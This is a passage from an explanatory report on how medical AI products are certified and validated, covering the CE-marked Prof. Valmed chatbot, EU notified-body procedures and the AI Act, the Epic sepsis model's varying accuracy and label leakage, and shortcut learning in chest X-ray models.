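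Prof. Valmed's certificate covers a limited use. The chatbot's instructions require users to have medical training and tell them not to base a decision on it alone, according to *Prof. Valmed after the CE mark*, an article by its competitor iatroX. The certified product therefore still relies on a physician to check its output.

In *Evaluating the First CE‐Marked LLM‐Based Chatbot for Evidence‐Based Neurology*, outside researchers Kirschner, Epping and colleagues (2026) asked the chatbot 130 questions drawn from American neurology guidelines. They rated 99 answers correct, 19 inaccurate and 9 wrong, and the chatbot refused the other 3 questions. With so few questions, the 76% score has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. The chatbot did significantly better than eight of the 16 other models or configurations the team had tested earlier, and significantly worse than one. The questions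 had already been published, so they might have been in the training data of any of the underlying models.

Kremer, Langballe and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic performance of Prof. Valmed, ChatGPT-5 Thinking, and OpenEvidence in rheumatology*, tested three chatbots on 60 case descriptions, many of rare diseases. The first suggestion matched the true diagnosis in 14 cases for Prof. Valmed, 16 for ChatGPT-5 Thinking and 21 for OpenEvidence, a free medical chatbot. No two chatbots differed by a statistically significant amount, though 60 cases are too few to reveal small differences. Prof. Valmed also often cited sources that seemed unrelated to the case, such as drug information sheets.

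Neither study shows that the notified body made a mistake. Kremer and colleagues point out that certification is meant to ensure risk management, traceability and quality control, and that these may even reduce accuracy somewhat. The three questions Prof. Valmed refused to answer all concerned the diagnosis of brain death, and Kirschner and colleagues suspect the refusals were a deliberate safeguard. Still, both studies give hospitals little reason to take the CE mark as a sign of better answers. Hospitals could not check the certification tests either, because the methods and results were not public when Kirschner and colleagues wrote.

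### Updates and audits

Prof. Valmed's manufacturer would probably have to go back to the notified body before replacing GPT-4 with a newer model. The rules are strictest for devices that have their own product certificate, chiefly those in class III, whose manufacturers need approval for any change that could affect safety, performance or the conditions for use. For other certified software, the manufacturer must report plans for substantial changes to its quality system or range of devices, and the notified body decides whether to audit again. Notified bodies also screen changes to the products themselves. For example, TÜV Rheinland, a large German notified body, lists a preliminary assessment of "significant change" notifications among its services.

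A developer could correct a spelling mistake on the chest-scan model's results screen without asking anyone. Retraining could alter which tumours the model finds, so the developer would have to report it to the notified body and probably wait for an answer. Requests to change existing certificates accounted for 9,724 (30%) of the 32,898 applications in the Austrian institute's more detailed count, which covers all kinds of devices.

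This gives notified bodies control over new versions, which CHAI's test letters did not provide, but it also slows improvement. Kirschner and colleagues warn that certified chatbots may fall behind uncertified ones because each new model has to go through change control. According to Tandem Health's *Tandems Coding Assistant is now MDR Class IIa certified*, companies typically move to quarterly releases when their products reach a higher risk class. Tandem hopes to keep releasing improvements daily, which can work only if most are too minor to need review. The MDR has no explicit counterpart to the FDA's practice of approving some updates in advance.

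Notified bodies also audit each manufacturer at least once a year, even when nothing has changed. They check how it handles complaints and review a sample of its technical files. Unannounced visits take place at least once every five years. Certificates last at most five years, after which the manufacturer must apply for renewal. An auditor might find that a manufacturer had done nothing about complaints from several hospitals that tumours were missed on one make of scanner. However, auditors visit the manufacturer, not the hospitals, so they depend on what hospitals have reported.

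When a manufacturer no longer meets the requirements and fails to correct the problem in time, the notified body must restrict, suspend or withdraw the certificate. Once the certificate is withdrawn, the manufacturer can no longer sell the product anywhere in the Union. CHAI's laboratories would not have had the power to bar a product from sale.

### Delays, fees and small firms

A manufacturer usually waits more than a year for a certificate. According to the Austrian institute, 65% of applications led to a signed contract within two months, but the assessment takes much longer. Among the 39 notified bodies that had issued certificates covering both a quality system and a product, 51% reported a typical time of 13 to 18 months from contract to certificate, 31% reported 19 to 24 months and 10% reported more than two years. Certificates for a quality system alone were somewhat faster, but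 62% of notified bodies still needed 13 to 18 months. These figures cover all kinds of devices, from implants to software. Prof. Valmed's 18 months were therefore fairly ordinary, even though the product was novel.

In the regulation's early years, a shortage of assessors and poor preparation by manufacturers threatened supplies of critical devices, according to the European Commission's 2025 proposal to revise the device rules. The EU responded by letting many older products stay on sale under the previous rules until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their class.

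By 2025 the shortage had turned into a surplus. Team-NB (2026), the notified bodies' trade association, reported that members had cut their assessment staff by 8% and their subcontractors by 21%. It attributed the cuts to manufacturers suspending applications while they waited for the revision. Members issued 175 certificates for AI devices under the MDR in 2025, 40% more than the year before, but new applications for such devices fell by half, to 86.

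Assessors now have time to spare, so the long waits are probably due more to their exchanges with manufacturers. Only 14 of the 52 notified bodies told the Austrian institute that more than half of the submissions they received were complete. Manufacturers might answer that the requirements are hard to follow, and small firms without a regulatory department probably struggle most.

Published fees give only a rough idea of the cost. TÜV Rheinland's *List of Standard Fees for Conformity Assessment Activities* (2025) sets €2,480 for an application, €400 for each notified change and €2,410 to €15,000 a year to maintain a certificate. Kiwa's *List of Standard Fees for Conformity Assessment Activities under the MDR* sets comparable flat charges, in local currency, of 3,000 for an application, 800 for a change and 1,250 a year for maintenance. Assessors' time costs far more. TÜV Rheinland charges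 €410 an hour for meetings about technical documentation, so 100 hours would cost €41,000. The manufacturer also pays for its studies and its own staff, and it may earn nothing from the product while it waits.

Coleman's cost argument is therefore a serious one in Europe, but he worried about poor hospitals, and the cost falls first on manufacturers. A rural clinic doesn't pay for the certificate directly, though it may face higher prices or have fewer products to choose from. A consultancy study for the Commission, described in RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates*, found that more than half of EU device companies have reduced their product ranges to cope with the rules.

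The revision would require notified bodies to give micro and small manufacturers a large discount. Team-NB objects that about half of these firms are based outside the EU, so much of the benefit would go abroad. But Team-NB has an interest in its members' income, and a foreign firm's product may be just as useful to a European hospital.

### Who chooses the assessor

Manufacturers choose and pay their notified body, much as developers were to hire CHAI's assurance providers. National authorities supervise notified bodies and can end their designation, which is a stronger safeguard than CHAI's disclosure rules. But Team-NB says that applications are falling and some notified bodies fear closure, which makes losing a customer matter more to them.

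In *Misaligned by design*, Stummer, Tsai and colleagues (2026) propose that manufacturers pay into a common pool and that someone other than the manufacturer assign the assessor. They also want independent reassessment after every substantive version change and publication of all results, including failures. Publication would be the easiest to introduce and would let hospitals judge the evidence themselves. Reassigning assessors would take more work, because a new assessor would have to learn each product from the beginning.

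The number of refusals doesn't show whether notified bodies are too lenient. By February 2026, notified bodies had refused 989 of 31,902 applications, or about 3%, most often because the product lay outside the body's designation or the application was incomplete. A manufacturer with weak evidence may also withdraw, or it may do another study and eventually pass, in which case certification has worked but isn't counted as a refusal.

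### The AI Act and the proposed revision

The EU's AI Act would give notified bodies more to examine. According to guidance from MDCG (2025), the coordination group of national device regulators, the Act treats medical AI as high-risk if a notified body must assess it, which includes all software in class IIa and above. Manufacturers of high-risk systems must keep logs, provide for human oversight and use training and test data that are relevant and sufficiently representative of the intended patients.

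Notified bodies would check these points during the same assessment. The Act entitles them to see the training and test data and, where necessary, the model itself. For the chest-scan model, an assessor could use this access to count how many scans came from each make of scanner instead of relying on the manufacturer's summary. If the manufacturer's tests don't satisfy the notified body, it must carry out its own. For models that keep learning, the Act doesn't require reassessment of changes that the manufacturer planned and documented at the first assessment.

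Manufacturers were due to meet the AI Act's high-risk duties from August 2027. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that month. The new date for AI in regulated products such as medical devices is August 2, 2028.

The AI Act's high-risk duties may never apply in their current form to medical devices. The European Commission's proposed revision of the device rules would move medical devices to a part of the Act's list of product laws where most of these duties do not apply directly. The Commission could write similar duties into the device rules later. The proposal would also replace the five-year limit on certificates with periodic reviews. The Act's provisions on data access and testing address the main gap in the present system, its dependence on the manufacturer's own account of its tests, though supporters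 of the revision can fairly argue that two overlapping laws would burden small firms most. In May 2026, Team-NB was still waiting for the vote on the revision and expected manufacturers to keep holding back applications until then.

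## The Epic sepsis model: one test result, many hospitals

A European certificate covers a product in every hospital that buys it, but the product's accuracy can differ between hospitals. Researchers have documented this in detail for the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns staff in American hospitals that a patient may be developing sepsis.

Sepsis is a severe reaction to an infection, in which organs begin to fail. One in three patients who die in a hospital has it, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Prompt antibiotics and fluids save lives, but early signs such as a fever or a fast pulse have many other causes.

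When Healthcare Innovation published *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*, 56% of US hospitals and health systems were using Epic Systems' electronic health record software. The sepsis model runs inside that software on data that staff already enter, so hospitals could add it without buying new equipment, and hundreds did.

Epic developed the first version from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. It is a penalized logistic regression, which is much simpler than the network that reads chest scans. Each item in the record, such as a pulse rate, a blood test result or a medication, has a weight. The model adds up the weighted items and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100:

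score = 100 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

The x values are the patient's data, the w values are the weights and b is a constant. "Penalized" means training discourages large weights, which limits overfitting. The score is supposed to be the patient's percentage chance of developing sepsis in the next six hours, as Karandeep Singh, a Michigan researcher, explained in Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. The model recalculates the score every 15 minutes. Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8 for alerting staff, and Michigan chose 6.

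### Michigan's test

In 2021 Singh and colleagues published an independent, retrospective test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults at Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or about 7%.

Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team measured 0.63. At the threshold of 6, the model flagged patients in 6,971 stays (18%), 843 of which involved sepsis. Its sensitivity was 33% and its positive predictive value was 12%, so staff would have had to examine eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. The same counts give a specificity of 83%.

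Clinicians had already treated most of those 843 patients promptly. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, or one for every 38 flagged stays.

Part of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's comes from different definitions of sepsis. Epic had used billing codes to identify cases and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, while the Michigan team relied on measured signs of infection and organ damage. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients. Another team that identified cases by diagnosis codes measured an AUC of 0.83 at its own hospital, as Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) note in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Michigan's low figure therefore doesn't only reflect a failure to generalize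 to new patients, and a laboratory that had accepted Epic's definition might have confirmed Epic's result.

### The same accuracy in two hospitals

Suppose a laboratory had certified the model with Michigan's figures of 33% sensitivity and 83% specificity. One buyer is a referral hospital where 7% of patients develop sepsis, and another is a community hospital where 2% do. The formula for positive predictive value gives very different results:

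At 7%: (0.33 × 0.07) / (0.33 × 0.07 + 0.17 × 0.93) ≈ 13%

At 2%: (0.33 × 0.02) / (0.33 × 0.02 + 0.17 × 0.98) ≈ 4%

| Per 1,000 patients | Referral hospital | Community hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 70 | 20 |
| Flagged, with sepsis | 23 | 7 |
| Flagged, without sepsis | 158 | 167 |
| Flagged patients for each case found | 8 | 26 |

Nurses at the two hospitals would respond to about the same number of alerts, but those at the community hospital would find sepsis less than a third as often. The community hospital's nurses might reasonably start to ignore the alerts, even though the certificate was accurate at both hospitals.

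A hospital can correct for this using only its own sepsis rate and the formula, without testing the model. But the correction assumes that the model's sensitivity and specificity are the same everywhere, and the evidence suggests they vary. Tests of the first version produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Some of that spread comes from differences in method, including how researchers defined sepsis.

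Researchers at Michigan and two other universities used over 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals to look for hospital characteristics that affected the model's performance. The model performed worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Chemotherapy patients may have a fever and abnormal blood tests without having sepsis, which makes sepsis harder to identify. Nine hospitals are too few to separate the effects of these factors. The researchers suggested that sepsis models may be most useful in hospitals with less severely ill patients. However, those hospitals also tend to have less sepsis, which lowers the positive predictive value.

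### Alerts that came after the doctor had acted

A sepsis alert is most useful before anyone suspects sepsis. In a hypothetical case, a doctor sees a feverish patient at 2:00 and orders antibiotics. At 2:15 the model receives the order, and the patient's score rises above the alert threshold. At 3:00 a blood test shows organ damage, and the patient meets the formal definition of sepsis. A researcher who counts every alert before 3:00 would credit the model with 45 minutes' warning, although the doctor had ordered antibiotics before the alert.

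*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) covered 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test often used to assess sepsis) before the patient met the definition of sepsis.

The researchers then calculated the model's accuracy in three ways. The AUC was 0.87 and the sensitivity 79% when they used every score up to discharge. The AUC fell to 0.62 and the sensitivity to 38% when they used only scores from before the patient met the definition. When they also excluded scores from after the first of those orders, the AUC fell to 0.47, no better than guessing, and the sensitivity to 20%. Only 5% of the patients flagged by then had sepsis.

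Researchers call this problem label leakage, meaning that the model's inputs contain traces of the answer it is supposed to predict. Epic's model used antibiotics as an input, and doctors give them to patients they think have an infection. Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, suggested in a news release that some of the data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion that the patient has sepsis" (quoted in *Epic’s AI sepsis model faces hurdles*, Becker's Hospital Review).

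Some of the drop occurs simply because records contain less information early in a stay. To check this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 under the strictest rule, a drop of 0.09 compared with 0.15 for Epic's model. This suggests that missing information explains much of the decline in Epic's model and clinicians' orders explain some of the rest. The strictest rule may also be somewhat unfair to any model. Patients without sepsis could contribute several days of scores, while patients with sepsis contributed only scores from before the first order, so they had fewer chances to reach a high score.

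Epic replied that several organizations had studied the model in other workflows and reported benefits for patients. A late alert could help if it made staff treat a patient faster. In a before-and-after study by Cull and colleagues (2023), the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital were 44% lower after a hospital introduced alerts based on the model. Dutta and colleagues caution that this study identified sepsis from billing codes. The hospital may also have started recording milder cases, which would lower the death rate among recorded patients even if the alerts prevented no deaths.

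### Switching the model off

In April 2020, three to four weeks after Michigan admitted its first COVID-19 patient, nurses reported too many sepsis alerts and the hospital paused them. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) report in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* that the hospital did this because the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. A feverish patient was now more likely to have something other than bacterial sepsis. Singh chaired the committee that made the decision.

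The increase also occurred outside Michigan. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) compared alerts three weeks before and three weeks after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The number of hospital patients fell by 35%, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert more than doubled, from 9% to 21%.

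The study counted alerts but did not measure accuracy, so it doesn't show that the model had become less accurate. Some of the additional alerts may have been correct, because hospitals had cancelled elective operations and the remaining patients were sicker on average. Even so, staff had to respond to more alerts during a crisis. A hospital could have noticed the change within days just by counting alerts.

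### The revised version

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a large set of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of earlier ones. Epic replaced the billing-code labels with Sepsis-3, a clinical definition that requires signs of both infection and organ damage. Customers can also train the model on their own patients' records. According to Epic, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using the second version by August 2025, and more than 100 still used the first.

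Currey and Tarabichi (2025) evaluated both versions in the emergency department of a hospital that serves many poor patients, and found an AUC of 0.90 for the new version and 0.77 for the old. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) then reported a larger test, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which covered 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. The new version outperformed the old at every site, but its results varied from site to site. The table shows the figures when each site sets its threshold to catch 60% of cases.

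| Health system | Sepsis rate | AUC | Threshold needed | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 96% | 20% |

MetroHealth and the Oregon hospital have sepsis rates close to the 2% and 7% in the earlier example, but their positive predictive values are much closer together. With Oregon's specificity, only about 8% of the patients the model flagged at MetroHealth would have had sepsis. The actual figure was 20% because the model performed better there. Correcting a certificate for MetroHealth's sepsis rate would therefore have made the model look worse than it was.

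The thresholds are just as hard to transfer. A threshold of 37 caught 60% of cases at Emory, but Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch the same share. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more cases.

The 60% figure also leaves out some patients. Epic advises customers to disregard first-hour scores for patients who don't yet have a blood count, and the researchers excluded patients who met the definition of sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed would reduce the sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%.

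High AUCs can also depend on including patients who are easy to classify. Dutta and colleagues ran the new version at the Mass General Brigham health system on 198,494 encounters in 2024. In 68% of them, the patient went home from the emergency department, and few of those patients had sepsis. The AUC was 0.89 for all patients but only 0.75 for those admitted from the emergency department, who are harder to classify. The overall AUC was 0.85 under a second common definition of sepsis and 0.94 under a third.

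The new version seems to depend less on clinicians' orders. At the four health systems, the AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. For correctly flagged patients, the median warning before those orders ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours. At Mass General Brigham, excluding scores from after orders for antibiotics or cultures made no difference under the Sepsis-3 definition, but excluding scores from after the first lactate test lowered the AUC from 0.89 to 0.75. Dutta and colleagues conclude that performance did not deteriorate significantly, which seems too generous given that drop.

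Doctors may also want to treat sepsis well before a patient meets the definition used to train the model. In a survey in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge*, 153 clinicians read accounts of eight real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of seven hours before Sepsis-3 onset. At Mass General Brigham, the median warning came 3.4 hours before onset. The clinicians surveyed knew they were reading about possible sepsis, so they probably recommended treatment sooner than they would on a busy ward.

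### What an outside laboratory would have caught

A good outside laboratory could have found the first version's worst faults before hundreds of hospitals adopted it. It could have measured the low AUC and high rate of false alarms using past records and its own definition of sepsis. It could also have detected label leakage by comparing the times of the scores with the times of the orders in those records. A training-data review might have raised the same suspicions more cheaply, since the billing-code labels and the use of antibiotics as an input were visible without running the model. But the review could not have measured how much these choices affected accuracy.

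Hospitals would still have needed local validation to choose a threshold, estimate the number of false alarms and find out how many patients develop sepsis before their first blood count. A laboratory could not have supplied these figures for every hospital. Local training makes this harder still, because the second version's parameters can differ between customers. A laboratory could certify Epic's method of building the model, but not each hospital's resulting model. All four health systems in the 2026 test had trained the model on their own patients, so the test did not measure how it performs without local training.

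Neither kind of test could have predicted the effects of COVID-19 from records that predated it. Both would also miss patients whose sepsis nobody recognized, because researchers applying the Sepsis-3 definition to records count only patients who had a culture and received antibiotics. If doctors miss a case and the model raises no alert, the test wrongly scores the missing alert as correct. Neither test could show whether the alerts save lives, because no test on records alone can.

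### The case for repeated local tests

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues argue in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced* that hospitals should use recurring local validation, which means testing a model on their own patients before using it and regularly afterward. The hospital first runs the model on past records. It then runs the model in silent mode, recording the scores without showing them to clinicians, and compares the scores with the patients' outcomes. It can use the results to adjust the model before turning on the alerts.

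Testing a model in silent mode keeps its alerts from affecting which patients count as sepsis cases. A live alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders can help the patient qualify as a sepsis case, which would make the alert look correct. The four health systems in the 2026 test already depended on sepsis alerts for patient care, so Wong and colleagues could not test the new version silently. They found no significant change in sepsis rates after its introduction, which makes a large distortion less likely.

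The argument for repeating the tests is that distribution shift can make any past result out of date. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) argues that a good result in one outside test is not enough to show that a model works where it will be used. Youssef and colleagues add that some models depend on how a hospital works as well as on biology, so they would want to know how a model for predicting readmissions could work equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai.

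The paper's case for local validation is strong for the sepsis model, which uses medications and procedures as inputs, but weaker as a reason to abandon outside tests altogether. A hospital that tests a model only after buying it has already spent money and staff time, and hundreds of hospitals could each discover the same fault separately. The two approaches can work together, and Nigam Shah, one of the paper's authors, was also the lead author of the proposal for a national network of assurance laboratories. An Epic spokesperson told the health technology reporter Vaidya that the company now recommends local validation.

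The main obstacle to local testing is the work involved. Mass General Brigham had to match the model's inputs to its own records and train the model on about 250,000 encounters. Staff then wrote database queries for three definitions of sepsis, checked them against 35 patients' records and ran the model silently for more than five months. Few small hospitals could do the same, and many hospitals that use predictive models have never checked the models' accuracy locally.

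Small hospitals also have too few sepsis cases to measure the model's sensitivity precisely. The two smallest hospitals in the Mass General Brigham study recorded 102 cases in five and a half months, an average of 51 each. By the formula used earlier for laboratory tests, measuring a sensitivity of 60% to within 5 percentage points takes 369 cases. At that rate, one of these hospitals would need more than three years to collect them, and by then it might have a new version of the model.

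A sepsis model at least takes less work to recheck than a model that detects cancer on chest scans. Once a hospital has written the queries, it can label new sepsis cases automatically, whereas radiologists have to read each new scan. Small hospitals that use the same record system could also share the queries and pool their results.

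## Chest X-ray models and the limits of representative training data

A hospital with too few patients to test a model can still ask for a review of the model's training data. Such a review relies on the assumption that a model will work on a hospital's patients if the training data resemble them. Researchers have been able to test this assumption thoroughly on chest X-rays because several large collections are public.

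### What a reviewer asks

Schwabe, Becker and colleagues (2024), in *The METRIC-framework for assessing data quality for trustworthy AI in medicine*, drew up a detailed list of questions for such a review. They screened 5,408 studies, kept 120 and sorted the qualities of medical training data into 15 dimensions in five groups. The table applies each group to the chest-scan model.

| Group | What a reviewer would ask |
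|---|---|
| Measurement process | How noisy are the scans? Who labelled them, and how often did the labellers disagree? Which records are incomplete? |
| Timeliness | How old are the scans? Have doctors changed how they diagnose the disease since? |
| Representativeness | How many scans are there, and from how many hospitals and makes of scanner? Which ages, sexes and races do they cover? |
| Informativeness | Do any scans appear twice? Are the diagnoses clear enough to turn into labels? |
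| Consistency | Do any records contradict each other? Do scans from different hospitals differ statistically? |

The reviewer has to know what the model is for, because the same data can suit one purpose and not another. A model trained only on clean, sharp scans may do badly at a clinic whose images are noisier. A developer may also have good reason to include far more cancers than a clinic would see, so that the model has enough examples to learn from.

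METRIC doesn't yet set a passing score or include a way to measure each dimension, so two competent reviewers could disagree about the same dataset. Schwabe and colleagues suggest starting with six dimensions: the three that make up representativeness, plus human error (which includes bad labels), consistency between subgroups and the relevance of the inputs.

### Faults that a review finds well

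Counting can reveal a group missing from the training data. If the developer intends the chest-scan model for adults of all ages but the data include nobody under 30, a table of ages shows the gap. Breaking the table down by diagnosis can expose a less obvious gap, such as when the data include plenty of people aged 20 to 40 but all of them are healthy. Counts by hospital and manufacturer show whether every scan came from one hospital or one manufacturer's machines.

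Labels take more work to check, but a radiologist can reread a sample. Even a low error rate matters when a disease is rare. Suppose 1% of the scans in a dataset show cancer, and the developer's software labels all of them correctly but also labels 2% of the rest as cancer. Of every 10,000 scans, 100 show cancer and 198 more are mislabeled as cancer, so about two-thirds of the cancer labels are wrong.

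A review can also detect leakage between training and test data, which occurs when information about the test cases gets into the training set. This most commonly happens when a patient has several scans and they are split between the two sets. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) released 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, an average of between three and four each. Suppose a developer puts a random 70% of such scans into the training set without grouping them by patient. If a patient has four scans and one of them lands in the test set, the chance that at least one of the other three is in the training set is 1 − 0.3³, or 97%. The model could then do well on the test by recognizing the patient's anatomy.

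Developers prevent this by putting all of a patient's scans in the same set, and a reviewer with patient identifiers can confirm that they did. METRIC doesn't list leakage as a fault. The nearest item is duplicate records, so a reviewer who followed the list literally might not look for different scans of the same person.

A description of the test set also shows whether the developer drew it at random from the same pool as the training data. *Machine learning for medical imaging*, a review of the field's methodological failures, describes this as common practice.

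### How an image network learns a shortcut

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the diagnosis in the training data but has no medical connection to it. Image networks learn shortcuts easily because they build every feature from the same simple operations, no matter where in the image the feature appears.

A filter might have three rows and three columns of weights, with −1 in the left column, 0 in the middle and 1 on the right. The network multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it and adds the results. The sum is 0 where the image is uniformly grey, but it is 3 × 200 − 3 × 10, or 570, where dark pixels with a value of 10 on the left meet bright pixels with a value of 200 on the right. The filter responds the same way to the edge of a rib and to the edge of the metal marker that technicians place in the corner of an X-ray to show left and right.

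Training then decides how much each feature counts towards the score. With the usual loss function for yes-or-no questions, the gradient for a weight w in the last layer is

∂L/∂w = (p − y) × x

where p is the model's score, y is 1 for a patient with the disease and 0 for one without, and x is the strength of the feature. Suppose hospital A's marker has x = 1 on its own scans and 0 on everyone else's, and the model begins by giving every scan a score of 0.1. If 34 of 100 scans from hospital A show pneumonia, the gradients add up to 100 × 0.1 − 34, or −24. Because the total is negative, gradient descent raises the weight on the marker. If hospital B has its own marker and only one case of pneumonia in 100 scans, its gradients add up to 9, and the weight on that marker falls. The model has begun to diagnose pneumonia by hospital.

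The calculation is the same whether x measures lung tissue or a piece of metal. Unlike overfitting in the sense used earlier, a shortcut doesn't show up in ordinary test data, because new scans from hospitals A and B carry the same markers and the shortcut works on them too.

### The pneumonia models that recognized the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained models on chest X-rays from the NIH, from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and from both together. They tested each model on new patients from those two sources and on 3,807 X-rays from Indiana University's network, none of which had been used for training. The table gives the AUCs.

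| Training data | NIH alone | Mount Sinai alone | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both sources had an excellent AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test, but most of its apparent skill came from distinguishing the two sources. On patients from either source alone, it was no better than a network trained only on that source.

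Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH ones. A rule that calls every Mount Sinai patient sick and every NIH patient healthy, without using the images, would catch 91% of the pneumonia in the two collections (its sensitivity) and correctly clear 80% of the other X-rays (its specificity). For a rule with only two possible scores, the AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity, here about 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a rule on their test set.

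A separate network could identify the source of over 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. The metal markers helped, but removing them wouldn't have hidden the source. When the team divided each of 100 NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough on their own to identify the source with at least 95% certainty. Differences in image processing or compression may explain this.

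To check whether unequal disease rates caused the problem, the team built five training sets. Every set had 10,000 patients from each source and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and only the split of pneumonia cases between the sources varied.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new patients from both sources | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
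| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The networks that did best at familiar hospitals did worst in Indiana. When pneumonia rates were equal, the results were almost the same in both settings. Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so its individual figures are imprecise, but the gap between its results and those from familiar hospitals is large at both extremes of the table.

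A careful data review could have caught the problem, because a table of pneumonia rates by hospital shows the imbalance immediately. A review that only counted sources would have wrongly reassured reviewers about the test AUC of 0.931, since a second hospital makes the data more varied. That variety may still have helped. The network trained on both sources had the highest AUC in Indiana, although the uncertainty is too great to be sure.

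Shortcuts also exist within a single hospital. A network could distinguish Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency department X-rays with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41% versus 33%). The two departments used portable machines from different manufacturers, and one machine's images were stored with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images.

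### COVID-19 models and image artefacts

Early in the pandemic, several teams reported networks that detected COVID-19 accurately on chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a network from similar data. The 408 positive X-rays came from an online collection of figures from scientific papers and other web sources, while every negative X-ray came from the NIH. Any consistent difference between the two collections therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

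The rebuilt networks did well on new X-rays from the same collections but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. To see what the networks relied on, the researchers used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the score. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted side markers, the edges of the image and the position of the shoulders.

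The researchers then edited the images to confirm the effect. In one pair of X-rays, they swapped the side markers of a patient with COVID-19 and a patient without it. For the patient with COVID-19, the swap cut the network's estimated odds of the disease by a factor of about 280, enough to lower a score of 99% to 26%. For the patient without it, the odds rose by a factor of about a million. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect.

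A data reviewer could have rejected this dataset within minutes, because no source contributed both sick and healthy patients. The team's second dataset was harder to fault, because its positive and negative X-rays all came from the Valencia region through the same research group. However, the negatives came from one hospital and the positives from several, and the two sets were collected at different times. Networks trained on this dataset also did well on X-rays from the same dataset and poorly on those from the other.

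Some shortcuts also work at new hospitals, so even an outside test may miss them. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could identify a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, on both familiar and unfamiliar images. If COVID-19 is more common in men at both hospitals, a network can gain accuracy at both by recognizing men. Zech and colleagues describe a similar risk with collapsed lungs. Many of the NIH patients with collapsed lungs already had a chest tube to treat the condition, so a network may learn to find tubes. Such a network would pass a test at any hospital that treats collapsed lungs in the same way, but would miss untreated patients in the emergency department.

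Training a model on data from the hospital that will use it does not guarantee that it will perform well there either. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) trained a COVID-19 network on X-rays from one institution and measured an AUC of 0.76. The AUC was 0.67 on a second set of 5,893 patients from the same institution, whose data were collected over a partly later period.

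### Race, and fairness at new hospitals

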